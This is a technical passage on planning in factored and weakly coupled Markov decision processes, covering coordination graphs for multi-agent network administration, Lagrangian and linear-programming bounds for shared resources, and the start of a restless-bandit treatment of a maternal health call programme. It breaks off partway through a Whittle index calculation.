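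Optimistic learning can also be computationally hard. An optimistic learner assumes the most favourable probabilities that fit its data, which encourages it to try actions whose effects are uncertain. In a factored model, the probability of a joint state is a product of local probabilities. If all of these are unknown, choosing the most favourable ones means optimising a polynomial, and even quadratic optimisation is NP-hard in general.

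### Machines that fail together

The formula for a factored MDP assumes that the machines' next states are independent given the present state. This may not hold in a real network. For example, two machines on the same power supply can fail at the same instant, and no arrow from the present step to the next represents that dependence.

The harm depends on how far the true probabilities are from the factored ones. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of next states. One step of the wrong model then misjudges the expected next value by at most $\varepsilon$ times the gap between the best and worst states. With $n$ machines that earn at most 1 each, this gap is at most $n/(1-\gamma)$. Adding up the discounted errors over all future steps shows that, for any policy,

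$$\big|V_\pi^{\text{true}}(x) - V_\pi^{\text{factored}}(x)\big| \le \frac{\gamma\, n\, \varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

A policy that is optimal in the factored model loses at most twice this amount in the true one. With ten machines and $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss is at most $1{,}800\,\varepsilon$. Since no policy can earn more than 100, the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.056. Errors from learning also count toward $\varepsilon$. If each machine's probabilities are off by up to 0.02, the joint probabilities can be off by up to 0.2, which is too much for the bound to be useful.

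This worst-case bound does not account for how the planner uses the model. Suppose two machines each have a 0.9 chance of working at the next step. If they fail independently, the probability that both work is 0.81. If every failure comes from a shared power cut, both work with probability 0.9 and both are down with probability 0.1. The two models differ by 0.18, but the expected number of working machines is 1.8 in both. A linear program with single-machine basis functions uses only each machine's own chance of working, so it gives the same weights and the same policy for both models. If the basis functions depend on neighbouring pairs, the shared power supply matters because the program then uses the probability that both machines are working.

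## An agent at each computer: factored actions and coordination

Suppose every computer now has its own agent, which decides at each step whether to reboot that machine. A single administrator had 31 choices, but with thirty machines the agents have about a billion joint actions, far too many for a linear program with a separate set of constraints for each action. The agents may reboot any combination of machines, so there is no linking constraint, and the reward is still additive. The machines remain coupled only through their effects on their neighbours' transitions.

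In the 2001 version by Guestrin and colleagues, each machine has a status (good, faulty or dead) and a load (idle, loaded or process successful), and the system earns a reward of 1 whenever a process finishes. Processes take longer on a faulty machine, and a machine that dies loses its process and puts its neighbours at risk. A reboot makes the status good again but loses any running process; without that loss, every agent would reboot all the time.

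### Actions as variables in the network

The single administrator's problem had one dynamic Bayesian network for each action. With thirty agents choosing between two actions each, that would require about a billion networks, one for each joint action. Guestrin and colleagues instead use a single network, with a node for each agent's action as well as nodes for the current state. The model is still a factored MDP, but it has no global action. On a one-way ring, a machine's next status depends on its current status, the previous machine's status and its agent's action. Its next load depends on its current load, its current status and its agent's action. Each dependency needs a table of $3 \times 3 \times 2 = 18$ rows, so each machine needs 36 rows regardless of the ring's length.

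The approximate value function is again a weighted sum of basis functions with small scopes. Their backprojections now depend on actions as well as states, so the value of a joint action splits into local terms:

$$Q(x,a) = \sum_j Q_j\big(x[C_j],\, a[D_j]\big).$$

Here $D_j$ is the set of agents whose actions affect term $j$. The weights come from the same factored linear program as before, which now eliminates action variables along with state variables.

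Which agents have to coordinate depends on the basis functions. A function of one machine's status has a backprojection that involves only that machine's agent. If every basis function is like this, each agent can maximise its own term without considering the others. A function of two neighbouring machines has a backprojection that involves both agents. For example, rebooting machine 5 may be worth more if agent 4 is also rebooting the dead machine before it, so neither agent can choose its best action alone. Functions of pairs usually describe the true value better, but they require agents to coordinate at every step.

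### Choosing a joint action

Once the agents have observed the state, only the actions remain to be chosen. A coordination graph has a node for each agent and joins two agents if their actions appear together in some term. Guestrin and colleagues use an example with four agents:

$$Q = Q_1(a_1,a_2) + Q_2(a_2,a_4) + Q_3(a_1,a_3) + Q_4(a_3,a_4).$$

The graph is a square with agents 1 and 4 at opposite corners. Action 1 reboots the machine, and action 0 leaves it alone. The table below gives example values for the terms. Each column heading lists the two actions in the same order as the term.

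| | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Q_1(a_1,a_2)$ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| $Q_2(a_2,a_4)$ | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| $Q_3(a_1,a_3)$ | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| $Q_4(a_3,a_4)$ | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Improving the joint action one agent at a time can stop at a suboptimal choice here. If only agent 3 reboots, the total is $2 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 10$. Changing the actions of one, two or three agents lowers the total, but changing all four raises it to 12.

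Variable elimination finds this joint action without trying all sixteen. It can start with agent 4, whose action appears only in $Q_2$ and $Q_4$. Agent 4's best action depends on what agents 2 and 3 do, so the agent finds it for each combination of their actions and stores the resulting value in a new function $e_4(a_2,a_3)$.

| $a_2, a_3$ | $Q_2 + Q_4$ if $a_4 = 0$ | $Q_2 + Q_4$ if $a_4 = 1$ | $e_4$ | Best $a_4$ |
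|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 | 1 |

Agent 4 has now left the problem, but $e_4$ depends on the actions of both agents 2 and 3, which shared no term before. Agent 3 goes next and does the same with $Q_3$ and $e_4$.

| $a_1, a_2$ | $Q_3 + e_4$ if $a_3 = 0$ | $Q_3 + e_4$ if $a_3 = 1$ | $e_3$ | Best $a_3$ |
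|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 + 5 = 6 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 + 6 = 7 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 7 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 7 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 + 6 = 8 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 8 | 0 |

Agent 2 then maximises $Q_1 + e_3$. If $a_1 = 0$, leaving its machine alone is worth $2 + 8 = 10$ and rebooting is worth $0 + 7 = 7$, so it would not reboot. If $a_1 = 1$, the values are $1 + 7 = 8$ and $4 + 8 = 12$, so it would reboot. Agent 1 compares 10 with 12 and reboots.

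The other agents recover their actions in reverse order. Since $a_1 = 1$, agent 2 reboots. The last row of the second table then gives $a_3 = 0$. In the first table, the row for $a_2 = 1$, $a_3 = 0$ gives $a_4 = 1$. The total is $4 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 12$.

Checking all sixteen joint actions would take 48 additions and 15 comparisons, while elimination takes 20 additions and 11 comparisons. A ring of thirty agents with two actions each has about a billion joint actions, but elimination takes 343 operations.

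### Induced width

As with the linear program, the amount of computation depends on the induced width $w$, which here is the largest number of agents that any new table covers. In the example, $w = 2$. With $g$ agents and $k$ actions each, there are at most $g$ new tables, each with at most $k^w$ entries, and each entry is a maximum over $k$ options. The computation grows at most in proportion to $g\,k^{w+1}$, which is linear in the number of agents if the width stays fixed. *Factored Online Planning in Many-Agent POMDPs* (2023) gives the same bound with $w$ as the exponent, because its definition of width includes the eliminated agent.

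A poor elimination order can lose this advantage. *Scalable Anytime Planning for Multi-Agent MDPs* (2021) gives an example with a chain of four agents and eliminates agent 2 first, which creates a table covering agents 1 and 3. Starting from either end of the chain would keep every table to one agent. The difference is much larger in a star with one server and twenty clients, where eliminating the clients first creates tables that cover only the server, but eliminating the server first creates a table that covers all twenty clients and has over a million entries. A simple rule is to sort the agents by their number of neighbours, as *Factored Online Planning in Many-Agent POMDPs* does.

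The linear program that finds the weights has its own width, which is often the tighter limit because the program also eliminates state variables. In Guestrin's thesis, the program's width on a ring was 4 with single-machine functions and 8 with functions of neighbouring pairs. If each variable has three values, the tables grow from 81 entries to 6,561.

### The experiment with up to a billion joint actions

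A network of $n$ machines with nine local states each has $9^n$ joint states and $2^n$ joint actions. Thirty machines have over $10^{28}$ joint states and about a billion joint actions. For a fixed kind of network and type of basis function, Guestrin and colleagues found that the total running time grew linearly with the number of agents. Guestrin used a new implementation in his thesis and describes the growth there as quadratic. Both rates are far below the exponential growth of the exact method.

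On one network, the "ring of rings", small rings form a larger one. The width of the linear program there was too large for basis functions over pairs of neighbouring machines. Only single-machine functions were feasible, so the agents did not coordinate when acting. The thesis plots policy values for up to 30 agents on this network, and for up to 16 on the star, where pair functions were feasible. The largest policies it evaluates therefore test the planning method but not the coordination graph.

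Guestrin and colleagues compared their policies with two learning methods that Schneider and colleagues proposed in 1999. In both methods, each agent learns a local value function by trial and error. An agent's update includes its neighbours' rewards in the distributed reward method, and their estimated values in the distributed value function method. The linear program with single-machine functions produced significantly better policies than either method on both the star and the ring of rings. On the star, pair functions improved the policies further.

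Guestrin and colleagues give as a reason for considering the first comparison fair that none of the methods communicates while acting. But the linear program knew the transition probabilities, while the learners had to learn from 10,000 iterations. The learners also observed only their own machines, whereas a planned policy can use a neighbour's status. Knowing the model probably doesn't fully explain the linear program's better results, since a learning method in Guestrin's thesis used similar basis functions without a model and did about as well.

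For networks of up to three machines, Guestrin could compute the true optimum. These are the values per agent on a ring, starting with all machines working:

| Policy | 1 agent | 2 agents | 3 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 4.27 | 4.16 | 4.16 |
| Single-machine functions | 4.36 | 4.27 | 3.96 |
| With pair functions | 4.36 | 4.28 | 4.16 |

The values for the approximate policies are averages over only 20 simulated runs, with margins of error between 0.16 and 0.24, which is why some are above the optimum.

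For larger networks, the policies could be compared only with a "utopic" upper bound, the value the agents could reach if neighbours did not harm each other. Guestrin describes the policies as near-optimal but shows the gap only in charts. For the star network, the chart's axis runs from 3.4 to 4.4 per agent, so even the weakest method fell short of the bound by at most about a quarter.

Guestrin and colleagues call the bound loose because a dead neighbour raises a machine's chance of dying by about 50 percent, and the bound leaves out the effect of neighbours. An optimal policy can therefore fall short of the bound. If the one-agent column of the table describes a machine without neighbours, the bound is about 4.27 per agent, and the true optimum for two or three agents is less than 3 percent below it. The bound would then be fairly tight on small rings. Neighbours would also matter little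 in this problem when the agents act well, so good results here would be weaker evidence about problems with strong coupling.

### What the agents must see and say

An agent needs to observe only the state variables in its own local term. On a one-way ring with pair functions, these are its own machine's status and load, and the status of the two neighboring machines. To choose a joint action, the agents pass messages along the coordination graph, including the links that elimination adds, such as the one between agents 2 and 3 in the example. The induced width determines how much they have to communicate.

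The agents can also avoid messages altogether if each one observes the complete state and they agree beforehand on how to break ties. Each can then run the whole elimination alone and carry out its own part of the result. So the agents need either to observe the complete state or to communicate at every step.

In both cases, someone must be able to observe the relevant state variables. When sensors are noisy or part of the state is hidden, the problem is a partially observable MDP, which is much harder to solve. *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs* (2014) extends coordination graphs to this setting, with local terms that depend on the history of actions and observations. If agents have private observations and cannot share them, each needs a plan for every observation it might receive. *Exploiting Structure in Cooperative Bayesian Games* (2012) treats an agent's choice under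 each possible observation as a separate variable to eliminate, and shows that the width must then grow with the number of possible observations.

### Dense networks

If every agent shares a term with every other, the first elimination creates a table over all the remaining agents, and the method saves nothing. According to *Self-Organized Polynomial-Time Coordination Graphs* (2021), even guaranteeing a joint action within a certain factor of the best is NP-hard in this case, where the factor depends on the number of actions per agent. In practice, one can use max-plus, in which neighbours repeatedly exchange estimates of how good each action is. It is exact on graphs without loops but has no such guarantee on others.

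Some dense networks have another kind of structure that planning can exploit. *Exploiting Anonymity in Approximate Linear Programming* (Robbel, Oliehoek and Kochenderfer, 2015) studies the control of an epidemic in which a node's risk depends on how many of its neighbours are infected, not which ones. For a node with ten neighbours, eleven possible counts can then replace 1,024 combinations. The width stays the same, but the tables become much smaller and the solution does not change. Robbel and colleagues report about a tenfold speed-up on random graphs with 30 nodes. They also solved a problem with 50 nodes and 25 agents that could not previously be solved, and their policy performed much better than a hand-made rule.

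In other problems, an agent might interact with many others but seldom with many at once. *Context Specific Multiagent Coordination and Planning with Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Venkataraman and Koller, 2002) replaces the tables with value rules. One rule might subtract 1,000 from the total value if two agents are facing each other in a narrow hallway and both move forward. When they are elsewhere, the rule does not apply and creates no link between them, so the coordination graph changes with the state.

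The graph can also shrink while the agents are choosing. Suppose agent 1 has three rules:

- add 5 if agent 1 acts and agent 2 does not;
- add 3 if agent 4 acts and agents 1 and 2 do not;
- add 4 if agent 1 acts and agent 5 does not.

If agent 2 acts, the first two rules add nothing. If agent 2 does not act, agent 1 gets at least 5 by acting and at most 3 by not acting. Acting is never worse, so agent 1 can commit to it, and the calculation no longer depends on agent 4's choice.

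In tests by Guestrin and colleagues, running times followed the same pattern as with a single administrator. Rules avoided exponential growth when every machine could affect machine 1, but took about twice as long as tables on ring networks. Guestrin's thesis also applies rules to a building crew whose members have different skills. The largest case had three houses, four agents, about 34 billion joint states and 6,144 joint actions, and took 64 minutes. In two one-house cases small enough to solve exactly, the policies were within 0.05 percent of the optimum.

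Rule-based coordination also worked with hand-tuned rules. According to the thesis, Kok and colleagues used it to choose actions for a team in the 2003 RoboCup simulation league, a robot football competition. Their team won every game, scoring 177 goals and conceding 7, and finished first of 46. This is good evidence for the method of choosing actions, but it does not test the linear program.

### Planning without a central planner

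So far, the agents choose actions together, but one computer with a model of the whole network has to solve the linear program first. Guestrin and Gordon (2002), in *Distributed Planning in Hierarchical Factored MDPs*, distribute this step too. They divide the variables into overlapping subsystems arranged in a tree. Each subsystem solves a small MDP and exchanges two kinds of message with its neighbours. One kind contains how often its current plans set the shared variables to each value. The other adjusts rewards, raising one subsystem's reward for setting a shared variable to a value that helps its neighbour and lowering the neighbour's reward by the same amount.

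Their example has two yes-or-no state variables, $x$ and $y$, and a discount factor of 0.9. The first subsystem sets the next value of $x$ and loses 3 whenever $x = 1$. The second earns 10 whenever $y = 1$, but it can set $y$ to 1 at the next step only if $x = 1$ now. Without reward transfers, the first subsystem plans to keep $x$ at 0 while the second plans as if $x$ will always be 1. A large transfer from the second to the first whenever $x = 1$ reverses both plans, so they still disagree. The transfer then settles at 9, the discounted value of earning 10 one step later. The first subsystem then gains 6 from each step with $x = 1$, and the second loses nothing by making the transfer. Both now plan for $x = 1$, which is optimal for the whole system.

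The process always ends after finitely many rounds, with the same solution that a central planner would get from the linear program. The policies are therefore no better or worse than before, and Guestrin and Gordon rely on the 2001 experiments as evidence of their quality. With this method, though, no subsystem has to share its full model, and identical subsystems, such as the cylinders of an engine, can reuse each other's plans. The method still needs a tree of small subsystems, and in a densely connected network, fitting the variables into a tree makes some subsystems too large to solve.

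## Dividing limited resources among many tasks

Machines in a network affect each other's chances of failing. Many other tasks don't affect each other in this way but still need the same repair crew, vehicles or money. Meuleau and colleagues studied a resource-allocation problem of this kind.

Each task alone is a small MDP that standard methods can solve. Meuleau and colleagues use heuristics to build an approximate plan for the whole problem from these separate solutions. They applied the method to problems with hundreds of state variables and thousands of tasks, far more than standard methods can handle.

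A small example shows how separate solutions can guide an allocation. Task A is worth 10 and task B is worth 6. An operator has three spare parts and can use one per step, and each part completes an unfinished task with probability 0.5. The operator first calculates the expected value of each task separately for each number of parts it could receive.

| | 1 part | 2 parts | 3 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
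| Task A | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 |
| Task B | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 |

The second stage divides the parts. The first part adds 5 if it goes to A and 3 if it goes to B, so it goes to A. The second adds 2.5 if it goes to A and 3 if it goes to B, so it goes to B. The third goes to A. This plan has an expected value of $7.5 + 3 = 10.5$.

The operator can do better by repeating the second stage after every step. If the first part completes task A, the other part reserved for A can go to B. This raises the expected value to 11.75, the best possible here. Each repetition is quick because the operator can reuse the table and only has to divide the parts again.

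### Kinds of linking constraint

Meuleau and colleagues had heuristics for several classes of constraint, and the planning problem changes greatly with the class. *Constrained Multiagent Markov Decision Processes* (2021), a survey by de Nijs, Walraven and colleagues, distinguishes instantaneous constraints from budget constraints. An instantaneous constraint applies separately at each step, like the limit on how many electric cars can charge at once on a local power network. A budget constraint covers a whole period, like a yearly maintenance fund.

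The standard weakly coupled MDP has instantaneous constraints, which limit resource use at each time step. The three spare parts are a budget constraint, because a part used now is not available later. Representing such a stock in the standard model requires adding the remaining amount to the state, and every task then depends on this shared variable.

The survey also distinguishes hard constraints, which must hold in every outcome, from soft ones, which need to hold only on average. A soft constraint can be reasonable for a power line, which can briefly exceed its capacity without harm, or for an advertiser who runs many similar campaigns. Hard constraints are especially restrictive when agents can't communicate while they act, because each agent's plan must then be safe whatever happens to the others.

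As de Nijs and colleagues point out, soft constraints are much easier to plan for. One reason is that they allow averaging over all-or-nothing choices. Suppose a task is worth 10 with two parts and nothing with one. A single part is useless under a hard constraint, but a soft constraint limits only average use, so the operator can toss a coin to decide between using two parts and none, which on average takes one part and earns 5. *Budget Allocation Using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes* makes each task's value a function of its budget and shows that the optimal function is concave, meaning that each extra unit of budget adds no more than the one before. This is why it was safe to hand out the spare parts one at a time.

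### Merging tasks that are already solved

With only a few tasks, the separate solutions can also speed up an exact calculation. Singh and Cohn, in *How to Dynamically Merge Markov Decision Processes*, start from two bounds on the value of a joint state:

$$\max_i V_i^*(s_i) \;\le\; V^*(s) \;\le\; \sum_i V_i^*(s_i).$$

Here $V_i^*$ is the optimal value of task $i$ alone. The upper bound is the one already given for two machines that share a technician. The lower bound requires rewards that are never negative. The decision maker can then always do what is best for the most valuable task and choose any permitted actions for the others, whose rewards cannot reduce the total. If waiting jobs incurred penalties, the neglected tasks could bring the total below this bound.

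The algorithm applies the Bellman equation to both bounds, which gradually brings them together. It discards an action as soon as the action's upper bound is below another action's lower bound. Suppose a technician can do one job per step, the jobs are worth 10, 4 and 3, and the first is available only now. Without discounting, doing the first job now is worth at least $10 + 4 = 14$ and at most $10 + 4 + 3 = 17$. Starting with either of the others is worth at most $4 + 3 = 7$, so the technician can rule both out without knowing exactly what the remaining jobs are worth together.

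Discarding actions also removes the states that only those actions could reach. If the decision maker must act before the calculation finishes, the algorithm picks the action with the highest lower bound. A new task can join at any time, and the algorithm then starts from the current bounds.

Singh and Cohn tested the algorithm on an agent that moves around a grid, earning 0.5 for each step it avoids a predator and 1 for each piece of food it finds. The predator heads straight for the agent at half the agent's speed. On a grid of 25 squares, each task has $25 \times 25 = 625$ states, because a state combines the agent's position with that of the predator or the food. The two tasks share the agent's position, so together they have $25^3 = 15{,}625$ states rather than $625^2$. They also share the agent's move, so the linking constraint here requires the same action in both tasks.

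Value iteration on the joint problem took nearly a million backups, each of which updates one state. The merging algorithm took a fourth to a fifth as many, after 5,000 backups to solve each task separately. Both methods updated only states that the agent reached, so the merging algorithm needed fewer backups because of its bounds and the actions it discarded. A simpler rule looks one step ahead and adds up the values from the separate solutions, as if the agent could then do what is best for every task at once. It required no further backups but performed well below the optimum.

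The saving is useful but does not remove the exponential growth, because the algorithm still stores values for joint states. The bounds also start further apart when there are more tasks. With a hundred equally valuable tasks, the upper bound starts at a hundred times the lower one, so the bounds would initially rule out few actions.

### Putting a price on the resource

The sum of the separate optima ignores the limit completely. Lagrangian relaxation gives a better upper bound by replacing the limit with a price. Let $c_i(s_i,a_i)$ be the amount of the resource that component $i$ uses, and let $b$ be the amount available at each step. For a price $\lambda \ge 0$, change the reward at each step to

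$$\sum_i r_i(s_i,a_i) + \lambda\Big[b - \sum_i c_i(s_i,a_i)\Big],$$

and allow every joint action. It is as if the decision maker could sell any unused amount at price $\lambda$ and buy more at the same price.

The best value in this new problem is at least the true optimum. A policy that respects the limit never has to buy, so it earns at least as much as before, and the decision maker can now also choose policies that exceed the limit. The new problem has no linking constraint, so it splits in the same way as fully separate components:

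$$J^\lambda(s) = \frac{\lambda b}{1-\gamma} + \sum_i H_i^\lambda(s_i),$$

$$H_i^\lambda(s_i) = \max_{a_i}\Big[r_i(s_i,a_i) - \lambda c_i(s_i,a_i) + \gamma \sum_{s_i'} P_i(s_i' \mid s_i,a_i)\,H_i^\lambda(s_i')\Big].$$

The first term is the value of selling the whole supply at price $\lambda$ in every step, and each $H_i^\lambda$ is the value of one component when its resource use is charged at that price. Every price gives an upper bound, so the method finishes by finding the price that gives the smallest bound. With several resources, each has its own price.

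In the example of two broken machines and one technician, each repair earns 1 and there is only one decision. At price $\lambda$, a machine alone is worth $\max(0, 1-\lambda)$, so the bound is

$$\lambda + 2\max(0,\,1-\lambda).$$

The bound is 2 at a price of 0, falls to its minimum of 1 at a price of 1, and then rises. This minimum equals the true value.

*A Langrangian decomposition approach to weakly coupled dynamic optimization problems* (Hawkins, 2003) applied the method to bandits, queueing networks, supply chains and online auctions. The best price is easy to find because the bound is a convex function of the price, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. *Weakly Coupled Dynamic Program* (Ye, Zhu and Zhou, 2014) gives a linear program that finds the price and all the component values together. For a hundred machines with two states and two actions each, the program has 201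 unknowns and 400 constraints, not counting the requirement that the price be nonnegative.

Raising a resource's price lowers the bound when the components would use more than the supply on average, and lowering the price does so when they would use less. As *Optimizing Treatment Allocation to Maximize the Health of a Population* (2026) describes, solving the relaxed problem at the best price is equivalent to maximising expected reward subject to resource limits that hold only in expectation. This equivalence also holds for continuous states and actions.

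Splitting the problem into components also works when the model is unknown. *Weakly Coupled Deep Q-Networks* (2023) applies this approach to the Q-function, combining small Q-functions for single components into an upper bound on the joint Q-function.

### From a price to a feasible action

The best price may not determine which action to take. At a price of 1, a repair's reward equals its price, so repairing both machines, one or neither are all optimal in the priced problem. At any lower price, repairing both is best, and at any higher price, repairing neither is best. No price makes repairing just one machine the only optimal choice, even though the bound is exact.

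The decision maker therefore needs a separate rule for choosing a feasible action. A natural one is to look one step ahead and pick the feasible joint action with the largest

$$\sum_i \Big[r_i(s_i,a_i) + \gamma \sum_{s_i'} P_i(s_i' \mid s_i,a_i)\,H_i^\lambda(s_i')\Big].$$

If every intervention uses one unit of the resource, dividing the resource only requires ranking the components by how much they gain from an intervention. Index rules for restless bandits are based on the same idea. If interventions use different amounts, ranking can fail. Suppose a technician has ten hours, and three jobs take 6, 5 and 5 hours and are worth 7, 5 and 5. The longest job is worth the most, in total and per hour, but it leaves too little time for either of the others, while the two shorter jobs fit in the ten hours and are worth 10 together.

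Choosing the best combination of jobs is a knapsack problem, which is a kind of integer program. Hawkins used integer programming to combine the solutions to the small problems into feasible policies, which appeared to be near-optimal in these applications. Another approach takes a relaxed solution, which gives each component a probability for each action, and rounds it by drawing actions at random from those probabilities. *Model Predictive Control is almost Optimal for Heterogeneous Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) notes that rounding is harder with general linking constraints, because the drawn actions must be jointly feasible.

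### A tighter bound that costs more

Adelman and Mersereau (2008), in *Relaxations of Weakly Coupled Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, compared Lagrangian relaxation with the approximate linear program, the method used earlier for networks of computers. The linear program approximates the value as a sum of functions, one for each component, and minimises this sum at the starting state. Its constraints cover every joint state but only the feasible joint actions.

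This bound is never worse than the Lagrangian one, because the priced value $J^\lambda$ is a feasible solution to the linear program. $J^\lambda$ is also a sum of component functions, with its constant term divided among them. It satisfies all the constraints because, for any feasible action, the unused supply adds a non-negative amount to the priced reward.

A small example in Adelman and Mersereau's electronic companion to the paper shows the difference. Two components share one unit of a resource, and there is only one decision to make. Component 1 can earn 1 in its state 1 by using the whole unit. Component 2 can earn 1 in its state 2 by using 0.6. Component 1 also uses at least 0.4 whenever it is in state 2. The last two columns give each method's bound for each starting state, after the method has minimised its average bound over the four starting states.

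| States of components 1 and 2 | Probability | True value | Linear program | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 2, 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2, 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.9 | 1 | 1.24 |

In the second row, each component could earn 1, but together they would need 1.6 units. The Lagrangian bound of 1.4 is what they could earn if actions were divisible, with component 2 fully active and component 1 active at 40 percent. The linear program avoids this error because it checks only whole actions. Its bound is tighter on average but not in every state, as the third row shows.

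The drawback is that the number of constraints grows exponentially with the number of components. The elimination method from the earlier sections doesn't apply directly, because a shared budget involves every component's action. The usual alternative is to solve the program with a few constraints, search for an omitted constraint that the solution violates, add it and repeat. Zhang (2022), in *Weakly Coupled Stochastic Dynamic Programs with Shared Signals*, points out that this search is an integer program and NP-hard in general. Adelman and Mersereau show that it is easy for restless bandits, where ranking the components is enough.

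### When the two bounds coincide

Zhang shows that the gap between the two bounds depends on how much fractional actions would help in the search for violated constraints. If they never help, the bounds are equal. Two conditions together guarantee this:

- the amount of resource an action uses does not depend on the component's state;
- the budgets are whole numbers, and the constraints have a property called total unimodularity, which ensures that some optimal solution uses only whole actions.

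Restless bandits satisfy both conditions because activating any component uses one unit. A standard model of airline booking also satisfies them. Each flight is a component, and a customer may request a trip with several flights. The linking constraints require the airline to accept the request on all the flights in the trip or reject it on all of them. Zhang shows that the conditions also hold for matching online advertisements to advertisers and for managing rental cars that customers move between locations. The example with four joint states fails the first condition, because component 1 uses different amounts in its two states.

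Under weaker conditions the bounds may differ, but by no more than a constant that does not depend on the number of components. The main requirements are that each component's rewards stay within fixed limits and that, in every state, the component has an action that uses the least of every resource. The gap stays bounded because, with $L$ linking constraints, an optimal fractional solution needs to split the actions of at most $L$ components. If the total value grows with the number of components, the gap becomes negligible relative to that value. The constant can be large over long horizons, though, since in some cases Zhang's formula for it grows exponentially with the number of steps.

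Zhang compared the two bounds for a firm that divides its limited production among up to 81 locations with uncertain demand. The Lagrangian and linear programming bounds differed by at most about 0.02 percent, but the linear program took 6 to 92 times as long to compute, even with several shortcuts. For large problems of this kind, the Lagrangian bound is the better choice. *Weakly-Coupled Multi-Action Restless Bandits* (2026) describes the same trade-off between tightness and computation.

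### Where a single price fails

Two bounds can be equal and still both be far from the true value. This can happen over a long horizon with two machines like the one in the first example, with the same repair cost of 0.4 and discount factor of 0.9. Both machines start out down, and one technician can make one repair per step. The true optimal value is 14.32, while the machines' separate optimal values add up to $2 \times 7.56 = 15.12$.

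A constant price does not improve on the sum because the technician is scarce now but will usually be idle later. Raising the price from zero by a small amount $\lambda$ adds $10\lambda$ to the bound, the value of selling the technician's time at every future step, but lowers the value of the two machines by only about $3.5\lambda$. The best constant price is therefore zero, and the bound stays at 15.12. The linear program also gives 15.12, so its extra computation does not improve the bound here.

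A price that changes over time gives a much tighter bound. Charging 0.76 for a repair at the first step and nothing afterwards reduces the bound to 14.36. The remaining gap of about 0.05 arises because the relaxed problem enforces the repair limit only on average. In its solution, each machine gets a repair at the first step with probability 0.5. At the second step one machine is down on average, but with probability 0.25 both are down, and the relaxed problem then allows two repairs.

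Adelman and Mersereau constructed a more extreme case, which Zhang analyses in detail. All $N$ components start in state 1, where activating one earns 1 and uses two units of a resource. Only one unit is available, so none can be activated. After the first step, every component moves permanently to state 2, where it supplies one unit per step but earns nothing, so the true value is 0.

With a discount factor of 0.9, a constant price of $\lambda$ reduces a component's gain from activation by $2\lambda$, but the units it supplies later are worth $9\lambda$. The best constant price is again zero, at which activating every component is optimal, so the bound is $N$ and the error grows in proportion to the number of components. If the price can change, charging 0.5 at the first step and nothing afterwards gives a bound of 0.5 for any $N$.

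In this example, Adelman and Mersereau's linear program gives the exact value of 0 only because it leaves out joint states that no policy can reach. Zhang shows that when the program includes constraints for all joint states, its bound is within 1.5 of $N$. The program's advantage here therefore depends on knowing which states to omit.

Another way to improve the bound is to enforce the linking constraints but let the decision maker know the future. Ye and colleagues simulate many possible futures and find the best feasible plan for each. A penalty based on the Lagrangian values offsets the advantage of foresight. In the example above, the Lagrangian value at the start is $N$. The only feasible first step earns nothing and leads to states worth nothing, so the calculation subtracts $N$ and gives the exact answer, 0.

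This bound is never worse than the Lagrangian one, but finding the best plan for each simulated future becomes exponentially harder as components are added. Ye and colleagues therefore also offer a version that needs less computation, which applies Lagrange multipliers to the resource constraints within each simulated future. *Self-Adapting Network Relaxations for Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* instead represents the linking constraints exactly inside a linear program, to keep information about feasible combinations that Lagrange multipliers average out.

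Prices may also have to respond to events that affect every component, such as a market change that shifts demand at all of a firm's locations. Zhang shows that if prices depend only on the current state of the market, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of components. Under mild conditions, prices that depend on the market's whole history avoid this, but there are many more of them to compute.

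## Choosing which patients to call: restless bandits

ARMMAN, an Indian charity, sends recorded health advice by phone to pregnant women and new mothers. About 22 percent of them drop out within three months. A live call from a health worker can bring a mother back, but health workers can call only a small share each week. If we model each mother as a small MDP with two actions, call or don't call, the weekly limit on calls is the only constraint linking the MDPs.

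This makes the problem a restless bandit. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. Each component is called an arm, and acting on it is called pulling the arm. The arms are called restless because they keep changing even when nobody pulls them.

*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) models each mother as either listening or not listening. She counts as listening if she heard more than 30 seconds of at least one message in the past week, and each week she is listening earns a reward of 1. The model uses four probabilities for each mother, which give her chance of listening next week from each state, with and without a call.

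### The Whittle index

The last section put one price on a shared resource. In 1988 Peter Whittle instead considered, for each state of each arm, the price at which acting and not acting would be equally good. That price is the Whittle index. Mate and colleagues define it equivalently as the smallest subsidy for leaving the arm alone that makes the two choices equally good. The index policy pulls the arms with the highest indices, up to the limit.

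Take two mothers with these chances of listening next week:

| | Listening now, no call | Listening now, call | Not listening now, no call | Not listening now, call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Mother B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Mother A rarely changes her habits, while mother B often misses a week and then returns without a call. Suppose neither is listening now. A call raises A's chance of listening next week by 0.3 and B's by 0.4, so a health worker who considered only next week would call B.

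The index also counts the weeks after that. Let $D$ be the difference in value between a mother who is listening and the same mother when she is not, and let $\gamma = 0.9$. At the price that equals her index, calling her and not calling her are equally good, so we can find $D$ as if nobody ever called her. For A this gives

$$D = 1 + 0.9\,(0.90 - 0.10)\,D, \qquad D = \frac{1}{0.28} \approx 3.57.$$

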